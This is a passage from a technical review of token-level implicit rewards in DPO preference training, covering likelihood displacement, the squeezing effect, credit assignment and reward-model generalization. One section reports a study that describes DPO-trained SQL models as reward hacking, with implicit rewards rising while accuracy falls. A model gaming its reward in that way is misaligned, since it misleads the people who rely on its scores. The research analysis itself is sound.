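Even when every token gets the same weight, the resulting changes in probability are very unequal. To see why, imagine a position with only two possible tokens, each with its own logit that training can change independently. The model gives the chosen token a probability of $p$. Raising that token's logit by one small unit raises its log-probability by $1-p$ units, and raising the other token's logit lowers it by the same amount. Gradient descent changes each logit in proportion to its effect, so the two logits move by $\eta(1-p)$ and $-\eta(1-p)$. The change in log-probability is the sum of both contributions:

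$$\Delta \log p = \eta\,(1-p)^2 + \eta\,(1-p)^2 = 2\eta\,(1-p)^2.$$

| Probability before the step | Change in log-probability, divided by $\eta$ |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0002 |
| 0.90 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 1.28 |

The same push changes a token's log-probability 6,400 times as much when its probability is 0.2 as when it is 0.99. The model starts training identical to the reference, so after one step the token's reward is beta times this change. Large token rewards will therefore appear first where the reference model spread its probability over several tokens, even if people cared equally about every word.

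For a rejected token the change has the same size and the opposite sign, but the changes diverge over many steps. As a chosen token's probability $p$ approaches 1, further updates have almost no effect. A rejected token's $p$ approaches 0, where each update has its greatest effect on the log-probability, so its changes slow only when the margin has grown enough to shrink the weight of the whole pair.

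This is a simplification because real logits share parameters, but it fits measurements from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where the gradient is also built from the gradients of token log-probabilities. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) found that tokens with a probability below 0.2 produced a gradient about eight times as large as tokens above 0.8. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that rare low-probability tokens accounted for most of the gradient and corresponded to the tokens whose log-probability had risen most by the end of training. Leaving them out of training made the trained model worse, so a large change at an uncertain position isn't just noise. Models often make their choices at these positions. However, a large token reward there is hard to interpret, because one would expect it with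 or without a strong preference about that word.

### Chosen responses that lose probability

Training often lowers the probability of the chosen responses. The loss depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected responses, which also grows when both become less likely, as long as the rejected one's log-probability falls further. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and define it as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while the loss also falls.

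DPO can lower the probability of the preferred token even in an extremely simple setting. In one experiment, each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in a single token whether it agreed. After supervised fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, the model was trained with DPO on one prompt with one pair of tokens, and this was repeated with ten different prompts. When the small model OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. In Llama-3-8B, training to prefer "Yes" to "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because the probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes".

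This result occurs because the logits in a real model all depend on the same hidden vector, which represents the prefix. Each token's logit is the inner product of that hidden vector and the token's own vector. A DPO step moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. This raises the logit of every token whose vector points in that direction, even if the token appeared in neither response. If the logits were independent, the step would raise the logit of "No", lower that of "Never" and leave the rest unchanged.

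A made-up example in two dimensions shows how "Yes" can win. Give "No" the vector (1, 0), "Yes" the opposite vector (−1, 0), and "Never", as a stronger and harsher no, the vector (1.5, −1). "No" minus "Never" is then (−0.5, 1). Moving the hidden vector by that amount changes the logits by −0.5 for "No", −1.75 for "Never" and +0.5 for "Yes". With a beta of 0.1:

| Token | Probability before | Probability after | Token reward |
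|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | 0.85 | 0.748 | −0.013 |
| Never (rejected) | 0.05 | 0.013 | −0.138 |
| Yes (in neither response) | 0.10 | 0.239 | +0.087 |

The margin has grown from 0 to 0.125, so the model has learned the preference. But the preferred token has a negative reward, and the token with the highest reward has the opposite meaning. This happens because "No" and "Never" are similar, so subtracting one from the other removes most of what they share, and what remains has little to do with saying no.

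For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the hidden vectors. It is the inner product of the summed hidden vectors of the two responses, minus the squared length of the chosen response's sum. They trained three models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, with scores that differed between groups. Chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict how much probability the chosen responses lost.

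In another experiment, Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own answers, but its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so training mostly pushed the probability of one refusal up and that of a similar one down. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores prevented the drop.

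Token rewards in the model that refused less would accurately record what training did. Refusals lost probability, so on average they would have negative token rewards. The data favoured refusal, however, so inferring its preference from these rewards would give the wrong answer.

Rafailov and colleagues offer a different explanation for falling likelihoods. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on only the chosen responses, which makes those responses typical of what the reference would write. Their token rewards are therefore negative on average, like those of any text the reference wrote. When Rafailov and colleagues skipped the fine-tuning, the implicit rewards of chosen responses stayed above zero. This can't be the whole explanation, because Razin and colleagues also found displacement in models that hadn't been fine-tuned this way.

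### Where the probability goes

Ren and Sutherland tracked a range of responses similar to the chosen and rejected ones during DPO, and the probability of every one fell. They attribute this to what they call the squeezing effect, which results from lowering the probability of a token that was already unlikely.

Consider a position inside a rejected response, some way past the point where the two responses diverge. The prefix there never occurs in the chosen response, so this pair contributes only a downward push, with nothing to push up instead. Pushing down one token changes the other logits as well. With independent logits, each of them rises by an amount proportional to that token's own probability, so the most likely token gains the most. One step of size 1 gives:

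| Token | Probability before | Probability after | Token reward (beta of 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 0.80 | 0.890 | +0.011 |
| Second | 0.15 | 0.087 | −0.054 |
| Third | 0.04 | 0.021 | −0.065 |
| Rejected | 0.01 | 0.002 | −0.168 |

Only the token that was already most likely gains probability. The second and third tokens lose almost half of theirs, although no training pair contained them. Ren and Sutherland proved for this simple setting that the rejected token's probability always falls and that the probability of the most likely other token always rises. They describe the losses among the remaining tokens as a trend, strongest when the distribution is sharply peaked and the rejected token is rare. They suggest this may be why models sometimes repeat the same phrases after DPO.

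If the rejected token had instead been likely, starting at 0.50 with the others at 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, the same step would have raised all three of the others. This helps explain why DPO tends to work better on responses written by the model being trained, since those are rarely improbable under that model. But using such responses doesn't guarantee a good result, because the pairs in the refusal experiment also came from the model's own answers.

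Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that shared parameters and the pushes on chosen responses complicate this mechanism in a full network. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports the same pattern in Pythia-410M, a small language model trained on Anthropic's dialogue preferences. Probability concentrated on outputs that were already likely, and low-probability regions lost a disproportionate amount. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* traces the effect to downward pushes that grow rapidly along directions where the loss curves steeply.

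A slightly negative token reward may therefore mean only that the token was not the most likely one at a position where training lowered the probability of a different token.

### A loss that ignores the total

In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) look for a cause that would also apply to methods without a reference model, such as SimPO. They point to the constant $Z(x)$, which cancels out of the DPO loss. Without $Z(x)$, nothing in the loss controls the combined probability of the two responses in a pair.

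They illustrate this with three possible responses, A, B and C, which start at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The only training pair prefers B to A. Here are two models that fit the pair equally well:

| Model | A | B | C | Margin | Implicit reward of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the total of A and B at 0.7 | 0.233 | 0.467 | 0.3 | 0.098 | +0.044 |
| Lets the total fall to 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.098 | −0.041 |

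In both models B is twice as likely as A, so with a beta of 0.1 the margins and losses are identical. But the chosen response has a positive reward in one model and a negative reward in the other. In the model with the negative reward, the most likely response is now one that nobody evaluated.

Im and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the loss that grows as the pair's combined probability, adjusted for length, moves away from its starting value. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the likelihood of the chosen responses then stayed roughly the same throughout training. The model's length-corrected win rate was 25.0%, compared with 21.7% under DPO, on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model compares the tested model's answers with GPT-4's. Its average score on general knowledge and reasoning tests rose 3.0 points from the starting model's, whereas under DPO it fell 3.3 points.

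This is weaker support for their account than it seems, because the new method also divides log-probabilities by length and uses different settings. When they removed only the penalty and kept the length adjustment, the win rate dropped by 0.7 to 1.9 points across three models. With SimPO, the penalty helped some models and hurt others. Poor control of the total is probably one of several contributors to displacement.

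Im and colleagues' measurements of single tokens bear more directly on shaded text. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after DPO, most log-ratios, before multiplying by beta, lay between −2.5 and 2.5. But the lowest log-ratio in a response was typically around −10, meaning that token had become about 22,000 times less likely. In Mistral-7B, the 5% of tokens with log-ratios below −2 accounted for about two thirds of the net fall in log-probability, as calculated from the reported totals. In OLMo-7B, fewer than 2% of tokens accounted for the same share. Im and colleagues argue that because the damage is confined to a few tokens, DPO can improve a model's writing while making the chosen responses less likely.

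Many of these outliers look unimportant. In Mistral-7B, the most frequent ones were full stops, line breaks and the word "the". In OLMo-7B, line breaks alone made up nearly a fifth of the outliers. The darkest spots in a shaded response will therefore often be punctuation. But these tokens are common in any text, so without a comparison with their overall frequency, we can't tell whether they are especially prone to extreme values.

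Im and colleagues explain the outliers by saying that a token's gradient is inversely proportional to its probability, but this overstates the effect of rarity. The gradient of the log-probability has the probability in its denominator, but the numerator shrinks with it, so the push on the logits stays bounded. A token with a probability of one in ten million is pushed hardly more than one with a probability of one in a hundred. Nothing restrains downward pushes, which seems a likelier source of values like −10.

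### Token rewards over the course of training

If uncertain positions move first and downward pushes continue, the pattern of token rewards should change during training. *Se-DPO* measured this in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct during one pass through 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The researchers saved 15 copies of the model, called checkpoints, at even intervals and used each one to compute token rewards for the same 200 samples. They ranked the tokens by the absolute value of their rewards. The top tokens early and late in training overlapped by 56%. If "top" means the highest fifth, as in their plots, two unrelated rankings would overlap by 20%. So the early ranking partly predicts the late one, but nearly half of the top tokens change.

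*Se-DPO* also examines where token rewards fluctuate most. For each position, it computes the variance of the token reward across the second half of the checkpoints and compares it with the reference model's entropy, a measure of how widely that model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The rank correlation was 0.86, and the relationship was weaker for tokens with larger rewards. The paper treats this variance as noise, but in a single run it also includes changes from whatever the model was still learning. Separating the two would require repeated runs with different random seeds.

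The researchers used these findings to change the training method. Their loss multiplies each token reward by a credit before adding it up, so the tokens of a pair no longer share one weight. To choose the credits, they regard each measured reward as a true reward $r^*_t$ plus noise with variance $\sigma_t^2$. Minimising the noise in the weighted sum, while holding the total signal fixed, gives

$$c_t \propto \frac{|r^*_t|}{\sigma_t^2}.$$

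Tokens with large, stable rewards get the most credit. Neither quantity is observable, so a very small neural network estimates the credit from the size of the current token reward and the reference entropy. The credits in each response average one. Training uses ordinary DPO for about the first 4% of steps, and after that the credits change continually with the model.

In a separate experiment, the researchers tracked these learned credits instead of the raw token rewards. They trained the model with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The top 20% of tokens by credit overlapped by only 33.6% between the early and final checkpoints. This figure measures the credit network's output in a different training run, so it isn't comparable with the 56%.

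To test whether updating the credits matters, they compared the method with a version that computes the credits once, at the end of the initial phase, and then freezes them. The results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct are below. ArmoRM and PairRM are the explicit reward models that labelled the training pairs. The AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard scores are win rates against versions of GPT-4, and the MT-Bench score is an average rating.

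| Labels | Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | DPO | 40.8% | 36.2% | 8.2 |
| ArmoRM | Frozen credit | 41.2% | 38.3% | 8.1 |
| ArmoRM | Updated credit | 50.6% | 43.3% | 6.9 |
| PairRM | DPO | 41.7% | 30.4% | 8.0 |
| PairRM | Frozen credit | 42.3% | 31.2% | 8.0 |
| PairRM | Updated credit | 47.2% | 42.6% | 7.4 |

Updating the credits raised scores over DPO by up to 9.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 12.2 on Arena-Hard, while freezing them brought very little gain. Longer answers explain only part of this, since with ArmoRM labels the AlpacaEval 2 score was still 9.2 points above DPO's after correcting for length. The lower MT-Bench ratings are a real drawback. With PairRM labels, the model scored above 9 for writing and role-play but only 3.9 for mathematics, 4.5 for reasoning and 4.6 for coding. Two smaller models, trained with LoRA, had smaller win-rate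 gains, and their MT-Bench ratings fell only slightly or rose.

*Se-DPO* concludes that fixed credits become outdated as training continues. But the credits were frozen about 4% of the way through training, when the token rewards were still close to zero, so they may have failed because they were frozen too early. Restarting training with fixed credits from a fully trained model would distinguish the two explanations.

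*Se-DPO* also suggests that the implausible importance other researchers have found on punctuation and line breaks is limited to early training, since the rankings settle down later. But in the main experiments, the step size shrinks towards zero at the end of the run, so the last few checkpoints will resemble each other whether or not the rankings are right.

### Choosing a checkpoint and allowing for uncertainty

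Developers usually decide when to stop training by looking at the loss or test scores, neither of which depends on how the reward is divided among tokens. Computing the token rewards at several late checkpoints, and ideally in a second run with a different random seed, therefore helps show which tokens stand out every time and deserve more attention.

Token rewards need a separate correction for the reference model's uncertainty. For example, at a beta of 0.1, two tokens each have a token reward of −0.05 if training cuts the first one's probability from 0.99 to 0.60 and the second one's from 0.20 to 0.12. Both get the same shading, but a reward this negative is common where the reference model was uncertain and takes a far stronger or more persistent push where it was confident. Ranking each token against others with similar reference entropy would make the first token stand out but not the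 second.

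## Whether the credit falls on the words that decided the preference

A token that stands out at every checkpoint, even among tokens with similar reference entropy, may still have had no effect on which answer people preferred. To test this, some researchers shade a few responses by score and point to the words that stand out, but these examples conflict. Others compare the scores with errors that people have marked, and DPO did poorly in one such comparison. Most use the scores to train another model and see whether it improves, but a model can improve even when the credit falls on the wrong words.

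### Summaries with planted errors

The best-known evidence in DPO's favour comes from a summary of a job offer. Rafailov and colleagues changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the job to a management position, then shaded each token by its implicit reward under Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model they had trained on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. The two altered phrases stand out, while the other tokens keep roughly the values they had in the original.

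The caption describes darker shading as a higher reward, which would mean that the model favoured the errors. But the paper also states that the model ranked the correct summary above the false one. Since the other tokens barely changed, the altered phrases almost certainly lowered the total by having lower rewards than the words they replaced.

Two summaries written independently differ in length, tone, order and content all at once, and any of these could explain a difference in token rewards. An edited copy holds nearly all of that fixed. The comparison is cleanest at the first altered token, because up to that point both copies have the same prefix $s$. If $w$ is the original word and $w'$ the false one, then for an ideally trained model the difference between their token rewards is

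$$\big[r(s,w) + V(sw)\big] - \big[r(s,w') + V(sw')\big].$$

The value of the shared prefix cancels between the two copies. This avoids the problem that credit can fall on words before the faulty one, because those words receive the same credit in both copies.

The design also guarantees part of the result. These models process text from left to right, so the first difference between the copies can appear only at the altered word or after it. The design doesn't guarantee that the difference is large at the altered word and small on the words that follow, or that "management position" stands out, as it does, when its prefix already contains the false salary. Rafailov and colleagues consider this a promising sign that the model can combine what it learned from separate examples.

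However, the edit does not control for surprise. The post puts the offer at $38,000, so the reference model must have assigned 38k a far higher probability than 250k. Through the squeezing effect, DPO can make improbable tokens even rarer whatever they mean, so a model that had learned nothing about salaries could produce the same shading. Replacing "38k" with "thirty-eight thousand", which is true but unusual in a summary of this kind, would help to separate the two explanations. If that phrase also stood out, the shading would be marking surprise.

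Rafailov and colleagues give two more examples, with "busted knee" inserted into a summary about taking up running again and "iPhone" into one about choosing a camera. In total, their examples cover three summaries and four altered phrases. They call their observations qualitative and ask for a larger study.

### Line breaks in arithmetic answers

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) report a much less favorable result in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*. They trained a large Llama model with DPO on correct and incorrect answers to GSM8K, a collection of school-level math word problems. In their main example, the token rewards peak at line breaks rather than at the amounts that matter, such as $7, $133 and an incorrect $135. The line breaks score highly in both the correct and the incorrect answer, so they don't help tell the two apart.

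Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that DPO uses the same network to write text and to score it, but a token can be probable without being good, as when a model assigns high probability to a wrong answer. The other is that dividing by the reference model's probability adds noise and produces outliers.

The point about outliers fits the extreme log-ratios that Im and colleagues measured. The point about confidence needs some correction, because a log-ratio measures how much a probability changed, not how high it is. Confidence still matters, because once an answer has set out a calculation, both models usually give the correct result a probability near 1, which can hardly rise. Whether to start a new line is often less certain, so its probability can change more. The low score on a correct $133 may therefore be harmless. The score on the wrong $135 is harder to justify, unless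 an earlier step had already made that result inevitable.

The picture's shading may exaggerate the problem. They rescaled the rewards to mean zero and variance one before shading. If most tokens have similar rewards, a few outliers take up most of the colour scale, and modest differences at the numbers become invisible.

*Se-DPO* attributes such noise to early training. Its measurements come from a much smaller model and from UltraFeedback pairs, so they don't test that explanation on the arithmetic answers. Anyone with the saved checkpoints could test it by shading the same answers at successive points in training. There is reason to doubt the explanation, because Chen and colleagues trained for a full pass over the data, which included 45,364 pairs for GSM8K, and Im and colleagues found line breaks among the extreme values of fully trained models, although those were extreme falls. *Se-DPO*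 also uses the size of DPO's own token reward as a stand-in for the size of the true reward, so its rankings can show that the credit stabilizes but not whether it falls on the right words.

Chen and colleagues' alternative, Q-RM, removes both suspected causes. Its network gives each token a free-standing score $Z$, with no reference model and no requirement that the scores correspond to probabilities. Training fits the averages of these scores to the preferences:

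$$p(y^+ \succ y^-) = \sigma\Big(\beta\big(\bar Z(y^+) - \bar Z(y^-)\big) - \gamma\Big),$$

where $\bar Z$ is the mean score over a response's tokens, beta is 0.2 and $\gamma$ is a fixed offset of 2. The derivation starts from the same theory of soft values as the log-ratio does. It then drops the term that would turn the scores into probabilities, on the grounds that this term is small when a model is nearly certain of each next token.

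Q-RM's shaded answers look better. In the same problem, it gives a high score to a correct 0.05 and a low score to the wrong $135. But its loss contains only the average over tokens, so, as in DPO, the preference data don't determine how credit is divided among them. If Q-RM does place credit better, the reason must lie in how its network learns. The shaded answers alone can't establish that it does, just as the altered summaries couldn't for DPO.

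### Flat shading and a reward for a wrong token

Other examples show more even rewards, without sharp highlights or peaks at line breaks. *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) shades two answers by per-token reward. The prompt asks for the numbers 5, 13, 99, 1 and 22 in descending order, and then for the first number. DPO gave most tokens nearly the same reward, but it gave lower rewards to several wrong tokens in the rejected answer, including "13".

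The margins are small enough that one would expect flat shading. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, the average margin after DPO was 0.54, which is less than 0.003 per token in a 200-token response.

Their remedy, DPO-BMC, begins with the data. GPT-4 rewrites each rejected answer, changing only the parts that are wrong and using the chosen answer as a guide, so that the two answers in the new pair share most of their wording. Training then multiplies the rewards of the tokens that differ by

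$$1 + \min\left(\frac{1}{p},\, \delta\right),$$

where $p$ is the model's current probability for the token and $\delta$ is a cap that worked best at about 3. Each differing token therefore counts two to four times as much as a shared one. After this training, the phrase "descending order" scores higher and the wrong tokens lower.

The figures reported with this example are for whole responses, so they don't measure how the reward is divided among tokens. DPO-BMC raised the average margin from 0.54 to 0.74, and the chosen response had the higher implicit reward in 73.60% of pairs, compared with 72.19% after DPO. Multiplying every token reward by the same constant would also raise the margin without changing any ranking, and many different divisions of the reward among the tokens would give the same percentages. In more than a quarter of the held-out pairs, DPO's token rewards add up to a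 higher total for the response that the label rejected. Some of those labels may be mistaken, but the shading can't show why these pairs were labelled as they were.

Jiang and colleagues also tested the two parts of the remedy separately. Plain DPO on the rewritten pairs raised a Llama 2 model's average score on question answering from 61.3 to 63.4. Keeping the original pairs but giving extra weight to the differing tokens raised it to 62.5. For a Llama 3 model, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 16.0% to 20.6% with the rewritten pairs and to 17.7% with the extra weight. Rewriting the pairs to isolate the error seems to help more than weighting the differing tokens. This fits how DPO's gradient works, since the opposing pushes on shared words come closest to cancelling when the two responses share most of their text.

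In the worst published case, a wrong token has an exceptionally high implicit reward under DPO. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, trained models to turn questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Running a query shows whether it returns the right result, so no human or model has to judge it. When the responses contained only the finished query, DPO slightly lowered accuracy on the Bird benchmark for six of ten models. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of queries that would not run rose from 2.0% to 19.6%. The wrong token is in one of these broken queries, and it never appears in the training data.

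No label can have favoured this token directly, so its reward must have come from a side effect of training, like the one that raised the probability of "Yes" when researchers trained a model to prefer "No" to "Never". The high reward shows that the trained model is far more likely than the reference model to write the token, but it doesn't show that anybody preferred it.

Liu and colleagues call this case reward hacking. They found that the average implicit reward of the model's own outputs kept rising after accuracy had peaked and begun to fall, which they interpret as the model mistakenly rating its outputs as better. Much of the rise has a simpler explanation, because the implicit reward averaged over a model's own responses is by definition beta times the KL divergence from the reference. It rises whenever the model moves further from the reference, whether its answers get better or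 worse. When the responses included worked reasoning before the query, the average reward levelled off along with accuracy, and DPO improved all ten models. The levelling off is consistent with a model that has stopped moving away from the reference, and it needn't mean that the model can tell when its answers have stopped improving.

### Training two models in opposite directions

One way to remove side effects is to change what the trained model is compared with. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *TIS-DPO*, trained two copies of the same starting model. One learned from the preference pairs as labelled, and the other from the same pairs with chosen and rejected swapped. Call them $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$. The score of a token is the log-ratio between them, which is also the difference between their log-ratios to the starting model:

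$$\log \frac{\pi_+(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_-(y_t \mid s_t)} = \log \frac{\pi_+(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} - \log \frac{\pi_-(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}.$$

At the start every margin is zero, so the first training steps of the two copies are exact opposites. Later they diverge in more complicated ways. If training makes a token rarer whichever way the labels point, that change has the same sign in both copies and tends to cancel. A change that depends on the labels tends to have opposite signs, and the subtraction adds the two parts together. Some invented probabilities show what this does to the scores:

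| Token | Reference | Trained on the labels | Trained on swapped labels | Log-ratio to the reference | Log-ratio to the swapped model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected word that the labels favour | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.50 | +0.10 | +0.68 |
| Word that both copies made rarer | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.69 | 0 |
| Word that the labels disfavour | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.30 | −1.61 | −2.71 |

Against the reference, a word that was already expected can hardly score above zero. The top row shows that such a word can score highly against the swapped model, because training has made the swapped model less likely to produce it. In the middle row, the contrast removes a strongly negative score that would have looked like disapproval.

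Other difficulties remain. A spurious feature of the labels changes sides when the labels do, so the contrast amplifies it along with everything else the labels teach. The scores also still contain the value of what comes next. In the ideal case the copy with swapped labels optimises $-r$, and the contrast, multiplied by beta, equals

$$2r(s_t, y_t) + D(s_{t+1}) - D(s_t),$$

where $D$ is the soft value of a prefix for the first copy minus its soft value for the second. Credit can therefore still arrive before the word that people objected to.

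An ordinary token reward describes how training changed the model, and computing it takes only two existing models. The contrast instead describes which way the labels push, which requires the preference data and another training run. If training made the word in the middle row rarer, the contrast would hide that change, even though someone auditing the released model would want to know about it.

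Liu and colleagues illustrate their scores with a question about using hacked customer data for marketing without getting caught. The highest weights fall on safety-related words in the refusal and on words that promote the dangerous advice in the compliant answer. The example is encouraging, but they acknowledge some noise in it, and it is again a single shaded pair.

### Token rewards as a training signal

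Most of the numbers in this literature come from experiments that use token scores. Chen and colleagues trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, using rewards from several much larger models. The table gives the average percentage of GSM8K and MATH problems that the model solved at the first attempt after this training, compared with 45.33% before it. REINFORCE is a simpler algorithm than PPO and has no separate network for estimating values.

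| Source of the reward | With PPO | With REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model for whole responses | 46.74 | 48.58 |
| Implicit process reward | 47.00 | 46.70 |
| DPO token rewards | 48.03 | 47.55 |
| Q-RM | 52.59 | 53.28 |

The implicit process reward is the log-ratio method of Yuan and colleagues, here trained simply to classify solutions as right or wrong. "Process" means that it rewards the steps toward an answer. PRIME, a 2025 method from Cui, Yuan and colleagues, also uses implicit rewards for reinforcement learning.

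DPO's token rewards did better than the whole-response reward with PPO but worse with REINFORCE, both on AlpacaEval 2 and on a reading comprehension test. The method of placing credit was the same with both algorithms, so the results measure how well a reward and an algorithm work together. Q-RM also had other advantages, because Chen and colleagues fed its scores directly into PPO as Q-values, skipping the usual estimation step, and tuned its settings while using recommended ones for its competitors.

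Even a win in a perfectly fair comparison would not show that the credit fell on the decisive words, because rewards that place credit on completely different tokens can have the same optimal model, as follows from Ng, Harada and Russell's result on reward shaping. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback works even though it gives the whole reward to the last token, which is rarely the word that decided the preference. The placement of credit mainly affects how quickly and reliably a model learns, and the best placement for learning may not be on the words a reader would mark as decisive.

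Several results suggest that the reward model that best locates errors isn't always the one that trains the best language model. Chen and colleagues trained another reward model on PRM800K, a dataset in which people labelled the correctness of individual steps in mathematical solutions. A language model trained against it with PPO peaked at 28.20% on MATH, while one trained against Q-RM, which used no step labels, reached 31.60%. The two reward models also had different training data, so this isn't a clean comparison.

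Jiang and colleagues had a language model score each token by how much it improved or harmed the response, then used those scores as weights in DPO. Question-answering performance rose only from 61.3 to 61.5, and mathematics performance fell from 48.3 to 48.2. If the model's judgements were good, assigning credit sensibly made almost no difference to the trained model.

Accuracy on whole responses also failed to predict which of the three models was best for training. Q-RM was best, but it came last in all four categories of RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. The explicit model came first in every category and DPO second. On reasoning, for example, the explicit model scored 87.21, DPO 84.67 and Q-RM 82.21.

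A more informative kind of experiment keeps the same weights but assigns them to different tokens. TIS-DPO turns its contrast scores into weights between about 0.6 and 4.5 for the tokens of a chosen response, and reverses the scale for a rejected one. With these weights, 96.7% of a Llama 2 model's replies to harmful prompts passed an automatic safety check, compared with 74.9% with equal weights and only 21% with random ones. The last figure is weaker evidence that placement matters than it looks, because Liu and colleagues describe the random weights as numbers between −0.5 and 1.5, the limits they had set for the scores. Taken literally, this means some tokens had negative weights, so the model was trained against the preference on those tokens, which could ruin training by itself.

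*Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a fairer control, which shuffles the weights within each response. The weights come from the gradients of an explicit reward model, not from DPO's log-ratios. With Qwen3-14B, the AlpacaEval win rate was 49.57% with the weights in their original positions, 32.62% after shuffling and 37.39% with no token weights, so the positions clearly mattered for training here.

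Yet one of Hu and colleagues' examples shows that a token can be useful for training without being the word that decided the preference. A response corrects the prompt's "Greek Empire" to "or more accurately, Ancient Greece", and "accurately" gets the very high weight. A person asked to mark what made the response good would more likely choose "Ancient Greece". The weight still makes sense for training, because once the model has written "or more accurately", a correction is almost bound to follow.

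### Comparing the scores with marked errors

The only direct test of where the credit falls is to compare it with errors that someone has marked. Gao and colleagues' ProcessBench results provide such a comparison, and DPO did poorly at locating errors in step-by-step solutions. But the results come from one very small model and concern whole steps. A model could find the faulty step and still penalize the wrong word in it.

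Edited summaries like the one about the salary would be an easy source of marked words, since whoever makes the edit knows where the error is. The structured records that Fodeh and colleagues studied would be another, since a few known labels decide whether the output is correct. With a few hundred such cases, one could count how often the altered word is among the lowest-scoring tokens.

That count should be compared with a baseline. The obvious one ranks tokens by how improbable they are under the reference model, which requires no preference training. False words are often improbable, so this ranking may find many of the errors. If token rewards do no better, the preference data have contributed nothing to the result. A second baseline, using a model trained on randomly assigned labels, would show how much of the result comes from the side effects of DPO.

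The result also depends on the rule for counting a hit. Jiang and colleagues found that, during training on rejected answers, the first token of a wrong passage typically had a low probability, while the tokens after it had much higher ones because they fitted what came before. Pythia splits "250k" into "250" and "k", and the "k" is likely once "250" is in place. A rule that required low scores across the whole marked phrase would count this as a partial failure, even though all the blame belongs on the first token. For the salary summary, a fairer test would be whether "250" ranks near the bottom and the first token of "thirty-eight thousand", in the same place, does not.

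## Why implicit rewards follow wording more than meaning

"Thirty-eight thousand" means the same as "38k", so a reward based only on a summary's meaning would be nearly the same for both. Implicit rewards can change a great deal under such rewording, seemingly in part because of the formula for the reward. Token rewards may therefore be higher for particular wordings even if the people who labelled the data cared only about meaning.

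### Worse rankings from the same data

The first evidence was a puzzling difference in how well explicit and implicit reward models rank new responses. A developer can train both from the same language model, on the same pairs and with the same loss, so one would expect them to do about equally well.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared implicit rewards with explicit reward models on six preference datasets in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained on one of three datasets, starting from Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B or Mistral-7B, and then measured accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher reward. On unseen pairs from the training dataset, the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the comparisons, practically a tie. On pairs from the other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90% of the comparisons, and the implicit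 rewards were about 3 percentage points less accurate on average and 7 points at worst.

Implicit rewards could beat an explicit reward model on familiar data but do worse than it on other data. After training on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, Mistral-7B's implicit rewards scored 81.1% on unseen Arena pairs, against 78.8% for the explicit model, but 62.6% against 64.6% on the other datasets. There were exceptions, such as Gemma-2B, also trained on Arena, whose implicit rewards scored 60.1% on RewardBench against the explicit model's 56.3%.

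The gap affected further training too. Lin and colleagues had a DPO-trained Gemma-2B write new responses, used either explicit or implicit rewards to pick the best and worst, and trained the model on those pairs. Two rounds raised its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 10.1% to 13.9% with explicit rewards, but only to 11.1% with implicit ones.

In a newer test, *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), an explicit reward model again did better than implicit rewards. Each prompt calls for one of four answers in different styles, such as a terse legal definition of armed robbery or a chatty explanation for teenagers. An explicit reward model from the Tulu 3 family preferred the fitting answer in 62.7% of pairs, compared with 55.4% for the implicit rewards of the family's DPO model. The explicit model picked the best of all four answers 39.3% of the time and the implicit rewards did so 31.1% of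 the time, while guessing would give 25%. These released models were not trained as a pair for the comparison, so differences in their training could account for some of the gap.

### Judging an answer without being able to write it

One explanation is that the implicit reward model has a harder task, because it must give correct answers a high reward by changing the probability of writing them. If solving a problem is harder than checking a solution, a model that must learn both could perform worse than one that only learns to check.

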